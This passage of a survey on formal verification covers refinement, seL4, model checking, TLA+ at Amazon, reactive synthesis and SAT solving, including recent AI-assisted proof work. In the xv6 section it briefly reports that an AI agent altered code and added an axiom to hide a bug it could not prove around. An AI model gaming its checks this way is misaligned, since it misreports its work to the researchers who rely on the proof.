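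The tool can analyse each procedure this way without knowing its callers. An earlier tool, SpaceInvader, explored whole programs from their entry points and verified pointer safety in device drivers of up to 10,000 lines. O'Hearn and three colleagues developed bi-abduction, which handled a three-million-line part of Linux. In 2013, Facebook bought the start-up that sold Infer. At Facebook, Infer analysed each proposed code change instead of the whole program, and O'Hearn reported that it caught thousands of bugs a month.

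To work at this scale, Infer does without a human specification, so it can look for memory errors and similar faults but cannot check whether a program computes the right result. It also doesn't follow the program from its entry points, so it can infer a precondition without checking whether the callers satisfy it. A failed proof shows only that there may be a bug, and programmers soon ignore a tool whose warnings are often false.

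### Incorrectness logic

O'Hearn addressed false warnings with incorrectness logic, which proves that bugs are real. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that every final state reachable by running S from a state in P satisfies Q. An incorrectness triple [P] S [Q] means that every state in Q can be reached by running S from some state in P. Here Q is an under-approximation, which may omit real outcomes but contains no impossible ones.

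When n = −1, the version of the counting program that takes an input n ends with y = 0 instead of −2. The triple [n = −1] S [n = −1, x = 0 and y = 0] proves that this bug is real, provided that some caller can pass −1. The proof can ignore all other inputs. An incorrectness proof may drop cases from Q, so a tool can stop exploring some paths and still be right about the bugs it reports, but it cannot show that there are no others.

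The frame rule can fail for incorrectness triples when a program frees memory. A Hoare triple can describe freeing a cell as {x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}. If we read this as an incorrectness triple, the frame rule would let us add x ↦ 1 to both sides. The precondition would then be impossible, since x cannot be in two separate parts of the heap, but the triple would still mean that the program can reach a state where x ↦ 1. One remedy is to record in the postcondition that x has been freed. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) has a single frame rule that works both for claims about all runs and for claims that some run exists.

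### Refinement

A concrete program refines an abstract one if the abstract program allows every behaviour of the concrete one. Any property that holds for every run of the abstract program therefore holds for every run of the concrete one. The abstract program can leave choices open, and the concrete program may settle them in any permitted way. Refinement is transitive, so engineers can go from a specification to code in many small steps.

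Refinement may not preserve secrecy, because secrecy depends on comparing different runs of a program. For example, a program that outputs a secret bit refines a specification that allows the output to be either 0 or 1.

Ralph-Johan Back turned refinement into a calculus in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and Carroll Morgan developed a widely taught version in the late 1980s. The calculus treats specifications as programs that can't be executed yet. Morgan's specification statement w : [P, Q] means "change only the variables w, and if P holds at the start, terminate with Q true". One statement refines another if, for every postcondition, its weakest precondition is at least as weak as the other's.

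The counting program with an input n starts as x, y : [n ≥ 0, y = 2n]. Let I be the invariant y = 2x and x ≤ n. The derivation has five steps:

1. Strengthen the postcondition to "I and x ≥ n", which implies y = 2n.
2. Split the statement into x, y : [n ≥ 0, I] followed by x, y : [I, I and x ≥ n].
3. Replace the first part with x := 0; y := 0. This is allowed because 0 = 2 × 0, and n ≥ 0 gives 0 ≤ n.
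4. Replace the second part with a loop, "while x < n", whose body is still a specification: x, y : [I and x < n, I and 0 ≤ n − x < n − x₀]. Here x₀ is the value of x before the pass, so n − x has to fall.
5. Replace the body with x := x + 1; y := y + 2, which preserves I and reduces n − x by one.

The result is the familiar program, already proved correct. The proof obligations are almost the same as in Hoare logic, but the programmer has to choose the invariant before writing the loop body.

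Data refinement also changes how a program stores its data. It uses a linking relation between concrete states and the abstract states they represent. Suppose the abstract program stores x and y, while the concrete program stores only x and outputs 2x at the end. The linking relation is y = 2x. It holds at the start, where both variables are 0. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterward, because the abstract program moves to (x + 1, y + 2) and the concrete one moves to x + 1. At exit, the concrete output 2x therefore equals the abstract y. This argument is called forward simulation, and by induction it matches every concrete run with an abstract one.

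### The B method and Paris Metro line 14

Jean-Raymond Abrial made refinement an industrial process with the B method. Engineers write an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations. A tool generates the proof obligations, which must be proved to show that the operations preserve the invariant. The engineers then refine the machine until it contains only constructs that a tool can translate into Ada or C, and each refinement generates further proof obligations. Abrial's later Event-B applies the same idea to whole systems. A model consists of events, each with a condition under which it may happen, and a refinement can add new events as long as they do not change the abstract model's variables. An abstract railway model might state only that two trains never occupy the same section of track, and a refinement could add signals.

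The Paris transport operator RATP chose B for line 14, the city's first driverless metro line, which opened in 1998. An earlier driverless project, line D in Lyon, had run into budget and schedule problems, according to Atelier B's *the big picture* (2021). Engineers at Matra Transport International wrote over 110,000 lines of B for line 14 and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. After the proofs were finished, functional validation found no bugs. The proofs don't cover hardware faults, so the software runs on a processor system that uses coded data to detect computation errors. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software has remained reliable for over 25 years. CLEARSY sells the B tool, so it has an interest in reporting success, and no version of the line 14 software was built without proofs for comparison.

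A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, collects effort figures for several later projects. One produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Only 3.3% of these obligations needed a person's help, which took 4.6 person-months. On the Canarsie line in New York, interactive proof, refinement and functional testing each took nine person-months. Formalising the requirements took 28, slightly more than half of the total.

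### The seL4 kernel

The best-documented case of refinement is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, connected three levels of description in the proof assistant Isabelle:

| Level | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | what each system call does | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
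| Executable specification | data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| Implementation | optimised code | 8,700 lines of C |

The scheduler shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification allows it to pick any runnable thread or the idle thread. The executable specification specifies a search through queues ordered by priority, and the C code implements these queues with pointers. The team proved by forward simulation that each level refines the one above.

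The first refinement proof has about 110,000 lines and the second about 55,000. With libraries and generated proofs, the total is 200,000 lines. The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly and boot code, and the hardware are correct.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need six person-years of proof. In the first refinement, 80% of the effort went into invariants, partly because of the frame problem. The team had to show, for example, that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel damages the scheduler's lists.

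Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips such as typos, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The first refinement had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which related to bugs in the algorithms or design. Dedicated testing would surely have found some of these bugs for less money.

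Changing the code could also take a lot of proof work. Adding a system call that combined existing ones took less than a week. Adding a new kind of access right changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that many other proofs relied on. The team still kept extending the proof, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs about the binary code and access control in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

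### Cheaper proofs and the remaining need for specifications

The effort of writing proofs and the need to write a specification first have long been the main objections to full verification. AI has quickly weakened the first. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps. By July, Kan and colleagues had removed the human proofs from the four core modules of Iris and asked Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved 217 lemmas from RustBelt.

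The original proofs are public, so the model may have learned from them. The researchers therefore added 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean, another proof assistant, and the agent proved these too. But in every case experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the argument into lemmas, which is a large part of the work.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project that tested the approach on a complete system. With the help of Claude agents, the researchers verified xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in 102 days, including the time spent on a new framework based on Iris. Their proof covers several processor cores running at once, whereas the seL4 team restricted its kernel to one core, with interrupts mostly disabled. It also covers the compiled binary. However,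 it contains no liveness properties, while the seL4 proof shows that every system call terminates. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because the MIT researchers could build on Iris and an existing formal model of the processor, but the reduction in effort is still enormous.

The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for every line of xv6. People would struggle to maintain a proof that long, but the agents repaired all the proofs within several hours after each change to the source code, though changes to specifications remained slow.

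The agents were much worse at deciding what to prove. They described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories as abstractions, and they needed help with ghost state and invariants for concurrent code. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it altered the code and added an axiom to hide the problem. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes was vacuous because it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

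A proof assistant can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem expresses what its users need. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in the language SPARK, and estimates that the cost of such assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Some defects still survived the proofs. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography worked for only one set of parameters, and a key derivation with transposed elements passed every proof obligation. Nobody had specified the properties that these programs violated. Only test vectors, trials with other implementations and human review of the specifications could catch such errors.

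## Temporal logic: checking finite designs and synthesising correct ones

The proofs of seL4 and xv6 run to hundreds of thousands of lines or more. A design with finitely many states needs no such proof, because a model checker can explore every state automatically. A Hoare triple describes the state in which a program stops, so it doesn't suit the requirements of an operating system or a network protocol, which is supposed to keep running. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for stating such requirements, because it can express the order of events on a run that never ends.

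### A lock for two processes

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) uses the example of two processes that share a lock. A process is in its noncritical region (N) when it doesn't need the lock, its trying region (T) when it is waiting for the lock, and its critical region (C) when it holds the lock. Two letters describe a state, so TC means that process 1 is waiting while process 2 holds the lock. When both are waiting, the state also has to record which asked first, so there are two states, TT₁ and TT₂. The system starts in NN, and each step moves one process.

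| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| NN | TN, NT |
| TN | CN, TT₁ |
| NT | NC, TT₂ |
| TT₁ | CT |
| TT₂ | TC |
| CN | NN, CT |
| NC | NN, TC |
| CT | NT |
| TC | TN |

The model has no steps within a region, so it assumes that a process holding the lock eventually releases it.

### LTL and CTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. It adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "implies" (→):

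- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds now or in some later state.
- G p: p holds now and in every later state.
- p U q: q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures that branches from a state. Each temporal operator comes directly after A, meaning "on every run from here", or E, meaning "on some run from here". For example, EF p means that p is reachable, and AF p means that p is unavoidable.

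| Requirement | LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| The processes never hold the lock together (safety) | G ¬(C₁ and C₂) | AG ¬(C₁ and C₂) |
| Whenever process 1 is trying, it eventually gets the lock (liveness) | G (T₁ → F C₁) | AG (T₁ → AF C₁) |
| It always remains possible to return to NN | none | AG EF (N₁ and N₂) |
| From some point on, process 2 never holds the lock | F G ¬C₂ | none |

The lock shows why LTL cannot express the third requirement. The lock meets this requirement because some path leads back to NN from every state. If we delete the steps from CN and NC to NN, every run of the reduced lock is also a run of the original, so the reduced lock satisfies every LTL formula that the original does. But the reduced lock can never return to NN, so it violates the requirement, which therefore has no equivalent LTL formula.

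The fourth has the pattern F G p, which *Branching Time Versus Linear Time* (Katoen, 2019) lists among those that no CTL formula can express. The obvious candidate, AF AG ¬C₂, is too strong. Suppose a server is up and may either stay up forever or fail once, be repaired, and then stay up forever. On every run the server is eventually up for good, so F G up is true. AF AG up is false because, on the run where the server never fails, a failure always remains possible.

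### Checking CTL by labelling states

To check a CTL formula, a model checker starts with its smallest parts and labels each state with the parts that are true there. For the liveness requirement, the main work is to find the states that satisfy AF C₁. A state satisfies it if process 1 holds the lock there, or if all the next states satisfy it. The labels therefore spread backwards:

1. CN and CT get the label, because process 1 holds the lock.
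2. TT₁ gets it, because its only next state is CT.
3. TN gets it, because CN and TT₁ both have it.
4. TC gets it, because its only next state is TN.
5. TT₂ gets it, because its only next state is TC.

After that the labels stop changing, so the labelling has reached a fixed point. NN, NT and NC stay unlabelled because they form a cycle on which process 2 uses the lock repeatedly and process 1 never tries to acquire it. All four states in which process 1 is trying have the label, so the lock meets the requirement.

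The other operators work similarly. For EF, the checker labels a state if at least one of its next states is labelled. For AG p, it starts with all states where p holds and removes any that has a next state outside the set, until there are none left to remove.

Scanning the whole graph in every round would be slow, so Clarke and Emerson's team used a depth-first search for operators like AF. The time is then proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states plus the number of steps between them. In 1986 their program checked models of several hundred states in seconds, and they thought the method would be useful for up to a few thousand.

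Liveness often depends on fairness. If we let process 2 stay in its critical region forever, process 1 may wait forever, and AF C₁ fails in TC. We may still want to know whether the lock works as long as process 2 keeps releasing it. CTL can't express this condition, so Clarke and colleagues redefined A and E to cover only fair runs, on which certain conditions hold infinitely often. A state has a fair run exactly when it can reach a cycle on which each of these conditions holds at least once, and a checker can find such cycles in linear time.

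### Checking LTL with automata

LTL needs a different algorithm, because its formulas describe whole runs and we cannot simply label states with them. The standard approach, which Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper published in 1986, searches for a run that violates the property. For the liveness requirement of the lock, it works as follows:

1. Negate the property. The result is F (T₁ and G ¬C₁), which means that at some point process 1 is trying and never gets the lock.
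2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. This one has two states. It can stay in q₀ for any length of time, and it can move to the accepting state q₁ whenever process 1 is trying. It can remain in q₁ only while process 1 does not hold the lock.
3. Build the product, in which each state pairs a state of the lock with a state of the automaton, and the two move together. Here it has at most 18 states.
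4. Search the product for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. Such a cycle gives a run that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds.

The nine-state lock has no such cycle, because whenever process 1 is trying, it gets the lock within four steps. If the design does not record who asked first, TT₁ and TT₂ merge into one state, TT, from which either process can enter. The search then finds the cycle TN → TT → TC → TN, on which process 2 repeatedly gets the lock while process 1 waits forever. This counterexample is an infinite run, but the checker can describe it as a finite path to the cycle, followed by the cycle itself.

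The search takes time proportional to the size of the product. The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so LTL checking can take time exponential in the formula's length, though only linear in the model's size. This growth is often tolerable because people tend to write short formulas about large models.

In theory, CTL takes less time to check than LTL, since the time grows linearly with both the size of the design and the length of the formula. In a 1998 talk, Vardi called this advantage "perhaps illusory". One reason is that LTL formulas can be much shorter. Katoen gives the example of a formula that is true when a graph has no route visiting each node exactly once. In LTL, its length grows polynomially with the number of nodes. The CTL version he describes lists every possible order of the nodes, and no CTL version of polynomial length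 exists unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems have fast algorithms. Engineers also seem to find single runs easier to think about than trees. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) notes that designers often prefer linear-time languages.

Results from this year's Model Checking Contest suggest that LTL's theoretical complexity matters little in practice. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,953 instances of 147 models, all of them Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent systems. With 16 GB of memory and at most an hour per run, the tool Tapaal correctly answered 58,135 of 62,496 LTL formulas but only 46,079 of the same number of CTL formulas. The two sets contain different formulas, so this is not a direct comparison of the logics.

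### State explosion and partial-order reduction

Checking time is linear in the size of the model, but the model itself grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten processes with ten states each can have up to 10¹⁰ combined states, and an eleventh process multiplies that by ten. At 20 bytes per state, storing 10¹⁰ states takes 200 gigabytes. This growth is called state explosion, and much of the research on model checking has looked for ways to avoid it. Symbolic methods, such as binary decision diagrams, bounded model checking and IC3, use formulas to represent many states at once.

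Partial-order reduction still explores states one by one but skips redundant ones. Suppose ten processes each take one step, and each step affects only that process's own variables. The steps can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but every order ends in the same state. If the property doesn't depend on the order, it is enough to explore one order, which passes through 11 states.

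SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs, uses this idea for communicating processes. In each state, it tries to explore only some of the possible steps. This is safe under three conditions:

- Nothing the other processes do can interfere with the chosen steps before one of them happens.
- The chosen steps change nothing that the property mentions.
- The search doesn't go round a cycle while postponing some step forever.

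The property must also avoid the operator X, because the reduction can change how many steps separate two events. How many orderings the checker can skip depends on the design. If all ten processes write to the same variable, the order of the writes matters and the checker can skip very few.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Engineers can also limit the number of states by checking a design instead of its code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done this since 2011 with TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language based on set theory and logic. An engineer describes the design as a transition system that includes lost messages, crashes and other failures. The model checker TLC then explores every run of a version with a limited number of components.

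The first big success was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested the code extensively with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which found several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms in a couple of weeks. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that TLC, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed the bug, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 high-level steps.

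In another case, a team knew about a bug that had appeared only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's fix, which had passed review, did not work. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. These accounts come from people who promoted TLA+ inside Amazon, but the bugs are specific and serious enough to be good evidence.

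Newcombe and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had no way to know that the code implemented the verified design. TLA+ also didn't help with sustained slowdowns, in which timeouts cause clients to retry and the retries add more load.

A decade later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) described how the company had dealt with these problems. Many engineers had found TLA+ too mathematical, so since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language for writing a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 storage team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and the team found several design bugs early. PObserve, a tool from 2023, compares logs from the running system with the P specification. This helps engineers check whether the code follows the design, but only for runs that actually happened. Engineers now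 study the slowdowns mainly through simulation.

The models have also made systems faster. After modelling a commit protocol for the Aurora database in P and TLA+, engineers found a way to commit in one and a half network round trips instead of two, without losing any safety property.

### Synthesis as a game

A computer that can check a design against a temporal formula might also be able to produce the design from the formula. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure to do this for circuits, which became known as Church's problem. Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969. The modern version starts from an LTL formula and is called reactive synthesis.

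Synthesis treats the system and its environment as players in an endless game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs and the system responds with outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the formula. A specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins against every environment, and that strategy is the design.

In the formula G (r ↔ X g), r is a request from the environment, g is a grant by the system, and ↔ means "exactly when". The system must grant at each step after the first exactly when there was a request one step earlier. It can do this with one bit of memory that stores the last request. Swapping r and g gives G (g ↔ X r), which requires the system to grant exactly when a request will come in the next step. Some runs satisfy this formula, but it is unrealisable, because the environment can wait for the system's choice and then send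 a request in the next step only if the system did not grant.

Synthesis can also produce a design that satisfies its specification but behaves senselessly. If we specify only that a lock controller must never grant both processes access at the same time and must eventually grant every request, the controller could simply give each process access in turn, whether or not there is a request. To exclude that solution, the specification has to forbid unrequested grants.

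Solving the game requires an automaton that tracks the formula. The Büchi automaton for the lock doesn't work here, because choosing its next move can require knowing whether process 1 will wait forever, and a real system must choose its outputs without knowing future inputs. Synthesis tools therefore usually build a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one move for each input and output. Making it deterministic can add a second exponential to the one in the translation from LTL, and 2^(2ⁿ) already exceeds 10³⁰⁸ at n = 10. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that doubly exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case.

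### GR(1)

One way to avoid this cost is to restrict the formulas. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar did this in 2006 with a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its liveness requirements have the form

(GF a₁ and ... and GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ and ... and GF gₙ)

where GF p means that p holds infinitely often. The a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are guarantees by the system. The specification can also restrict the initial state and the single steps of each player. Many practical requirements fit this form after small changes. "Every request eventually gets a grant", for example, becomes "infinitely often, no request is pending", with one extra bit that records whether a request is pending.

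Computing nested fixed points, similar to those in CTL checking, solves a GR(1) game without determinisation. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of states. But the number of states doubles with each new true/false variable, so large designs remain hard to synthesise.

The assumptions can lead to another kind of silly design. Suppose a warehouse robot must keep delivering parcels, assuming that a door opens infinitely often. A controller that parks the robot against the door makes the assumption false, so it satisfies the specification without delivering anything.

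When a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a winning strategy, and a tool can return that strategy as a kind of counterexample. The engineer can often see from the strategy which assumption is missing.

### Synthesis tools and language models

Tools for full LTL do much better than the worst case suggests. At the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, and SemML solved 1,295. But many of the problems are easy. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) ran four tools on almost the same set. All four solved 924 problems in under ten seconds, and none solved another 128 within 30 minutes. The new version of SemML produced circuits or proofs of unrealisability for 1,375 problems, 45 more than the next best tool. It builds the automaton piece by piece and uses machine learning to guess which pieces matter.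 As with guessed invariants, a bad guess slows the tool down but doesn't make the result wrong.

Language models have recently overtaken these tools, though they did worse in the first comparison. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realisable problems, with a medium reasoning setting and no feedback. It solved 229, while ltlsynt solved 396. GPT-5's score depended heavily on the output format, falling to 150 when it had to write circuits gate by gate.

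Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) combined newer language models with a model checker. The language model writes either a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware language, or an environment strategy to show that the specification is unrealisable. The model checker then proves the answer correct or returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to try again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123. The paper compares these results with those from the 2025 competition, not with the new SemML's, so the lead over the best conventional tool is probably nearer 90 problems than the 170 it reports.

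The same method can handle parameterised synthesis, which asks for one design that works for any number of clients. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every proposed solution. Schmitt and colleagues therefore checked each design only for particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition's version of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced designs that passed for 38 of 57 specifications, but passing does not prove that a design works for larger numbers of clients.

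They also replaced the temporal formulas with plain English descriptions of 57 problems. Gemini wrote correct circuits for 31 of them directly, and for 30 when it first translated the English into a formal specification. The best conventional tools solved 19 of the same problems from the formal versions. The researchers checked the circuits against existing formal specifications. An engineer who starts with only an English description has no such specification, and has to read the model's translation to check that it matches what they meant.

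## SAT solving and analysis within small bounds

A model checker that stores states one by one runs out of memory on large designs. A short formula can describe a huge set of possibilities, and a SAT solver can search that set without listing every member. To verify a design, engineers write a formula that is true exactly when the design violates its specification. Any values that make the formula true are a counterexample. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable and the specification holds.

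### Clauses and DPLL

SAT solvers work with formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and". A tool can translate a circuit into CNF gate by gate. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b). To check that an optimised circuit still computes the same function, engineers encode the old and new versions in one formula, with the same inputs and the requirement that some output differs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent.

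Solvers spend most of their time on unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true. Making it true may force a literal in another clause in the same way, and so on. If every literal in a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict.

The DPLL algorithm, which Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed in the early 1960s, combines propagation with guessing:

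1. Propagate until nothing changes.
2. If there is a conflict, go back to the latest guess whose other value is still untried, and try that value. If there is no such guess, the formula is unsatisfiable.
3. If every variable has a value, the formula is satisfiable.
4. Otherwise, guess a value for some variable and return to step 1.

### Clause learning

DPLL does not record why a conflict happened, so it can run into the same conflict many times. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) prevents this by adding a new clause after each conflict. Armin Biere, who has written several leading solvers, lists GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal CDCL programs.

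Take the clauses (¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x3 ∨ x4), (¬x5 ∨ x6) and (¬x2 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ ¬x6), and suppose the solver guesses that x1, x3 and x5 are true, in that order:

| Level | Guess | Result of propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | x2 is true |
| 2 | x3 | x4 is true |
| 3 | x5 | x6 is true, and every literal of the fourth clause is false |

The solver records these steps in an implication graph, where arrows run from values to the values they forced. Arrows run from x2, x5 and x6 to the conflict, and from x5 to x6. No path runs from x3 or x4 to the conflict, so the second guess did not contribute to it.

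The solver finds the new clause by working backward through the graph with the resolution rule, which derives (A ∨ B) from (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x). It resolves the false clause (¬x2 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ ¬x6) with (¬x5 ∨ x6), which forced x6, and gets (¬x2 ∨ ¬x5). It can stop there, because only one literal in this clause, ¬x5, got its value at the current level.

The solver then backjumps to level 1, because that is where the other literal in the learned clause got its value. This undoes the guesses on both x5 and x3. Since x2 is still true, the learned clause immediately forces x5 to be false. All four clauses can then be satisfied, for example with x3 and x4 true and x6 set to either value.

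DPLL would have kept x3 and tried x5 = false, which works equally well here. But in a larger formula that branch might fail too. DPLL would then change x3, guess x5 = true again and reach the same conflict. With twenty irrelevant guesses in between, it could repeat that conflict about a million times.

Chaff made this search much faster. It watches two literals in each clause and looks at the clause again only when one of them becomes false. When it has to guess, it gives priority to variables from recent conflicts. It also restarts often, dropping all its guesses but keeping learned clauses, which limits the damage from a bad early guess. SMT solvers build on the same procedure, and so does NeuralSAT, a verifier for neural networks.

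### NP-completeness and solving in practice

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. This means that SAT is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and that every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into SAT. An algorithm that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP.

That question was still open at the end of November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), but AI had just settled two related ones. In October, models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables, where each clause has at most three literals, takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose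 exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, with a proof formalised in Lean. In November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

These results have not made solvers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

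Worst-case theory is a poor guide to how SAT solvers perform in practice. Solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*), while random formulas can be very hard. Formulas from real designs have structure that a solver can exploit. In a circuit, for example, fixing the inputs determines every other signal by propagation, and a conflict often involves only a small part of the design, so the learned clause is short. Researchers cannot fully explain why solvers do so well on these formulas, and predicting how long a solver will take on a given formula remains difficult.

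The annual SAT Competition measures progress on formulas that its organisers choose to be challenging, so its solve rates do not represent everyday industrial use. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The 2026 winner solved 276 under the same time limit, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by a research group that competes in the event. The rules in *Competition Tracks* (SAT Competition) provided for 300 to 600 formulas, which puts the 2026 rate between 46% and 92%. In the parallel tracks, the group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each.

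Better algorithms account for part of the progress. Biere ran earlier winners on the 2022 formulas, all on the same hardware. The winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas, and the 2021 winner solved 284.

### Pigeonhole formulas

Some small formulas are too hard for CDCL. For example, the pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. It is obviously unsatisfiable, because there are more pigeons than holes. The formula has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a clause for each pigeon ("it is in hole 1 or hole 2 or ..."), and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons ("they are not both in it"). With ten holes, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

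In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit in n holes without sharing, has a length exponential in n. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) derives its learned clauses by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" amounts to a resolution proof, and Haken's bound applies whatever guesses or restarts the solver makes.

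The bound limits resolution, but the problem itself is easy for a program that counts pigeons and holes. Solvers can therefore avoid this limit by reasoning in other ways. For instance, because the pigeons are interchangeable, a solver can add clauses that exclude all but one of many equivalent arrangements. The 2026 main-track winner combines such symmetry breaking with a CDCL solver called Kissat. Green and colleagues give another example in which CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for systems of exclusive-or constraints, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, solves them in polynomial time.

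### Solvers written by AI agents

Language models have recently become good at improving solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from NVIDIA had Claude agents repeatedly rewrite five solvers from the 2024 competition, using results on the 2024 formulas as feedback. The best solver they produced solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, compared with 334 for the official 2025 winner on the same machines. According to Green and colleagues, the winner's developers had also used language models, although the paper calls it human-designed.

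Green and colleagues sorted formulas into 189 families by origin and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a solver from scratch for each family, at an average cost of $37. They tested each solver on formulas that the agent had not seen. On 64% of the families, the new solver matched or beat the best of four past competition winners, and the average speed-up was fivefold, including the time for checking answers. One solver detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows by counting that there are too many rooks for the rows, a kind of argument that resolution cannot express briefly.

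A general solver assembled from more than a hundred prototype specialist solvers won what the paper calls "the SAT track" in 2026. This probably means the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because the solver with symmetry breaking won the main track overall.

### Checkable proofs

Users don't have to trust an AI-written solver, because it can provide evidence for its answers. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver outputs a satisfying assignment, which a checker can substitute into the clauses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver outputs a proof, usually in a format called DRAT.

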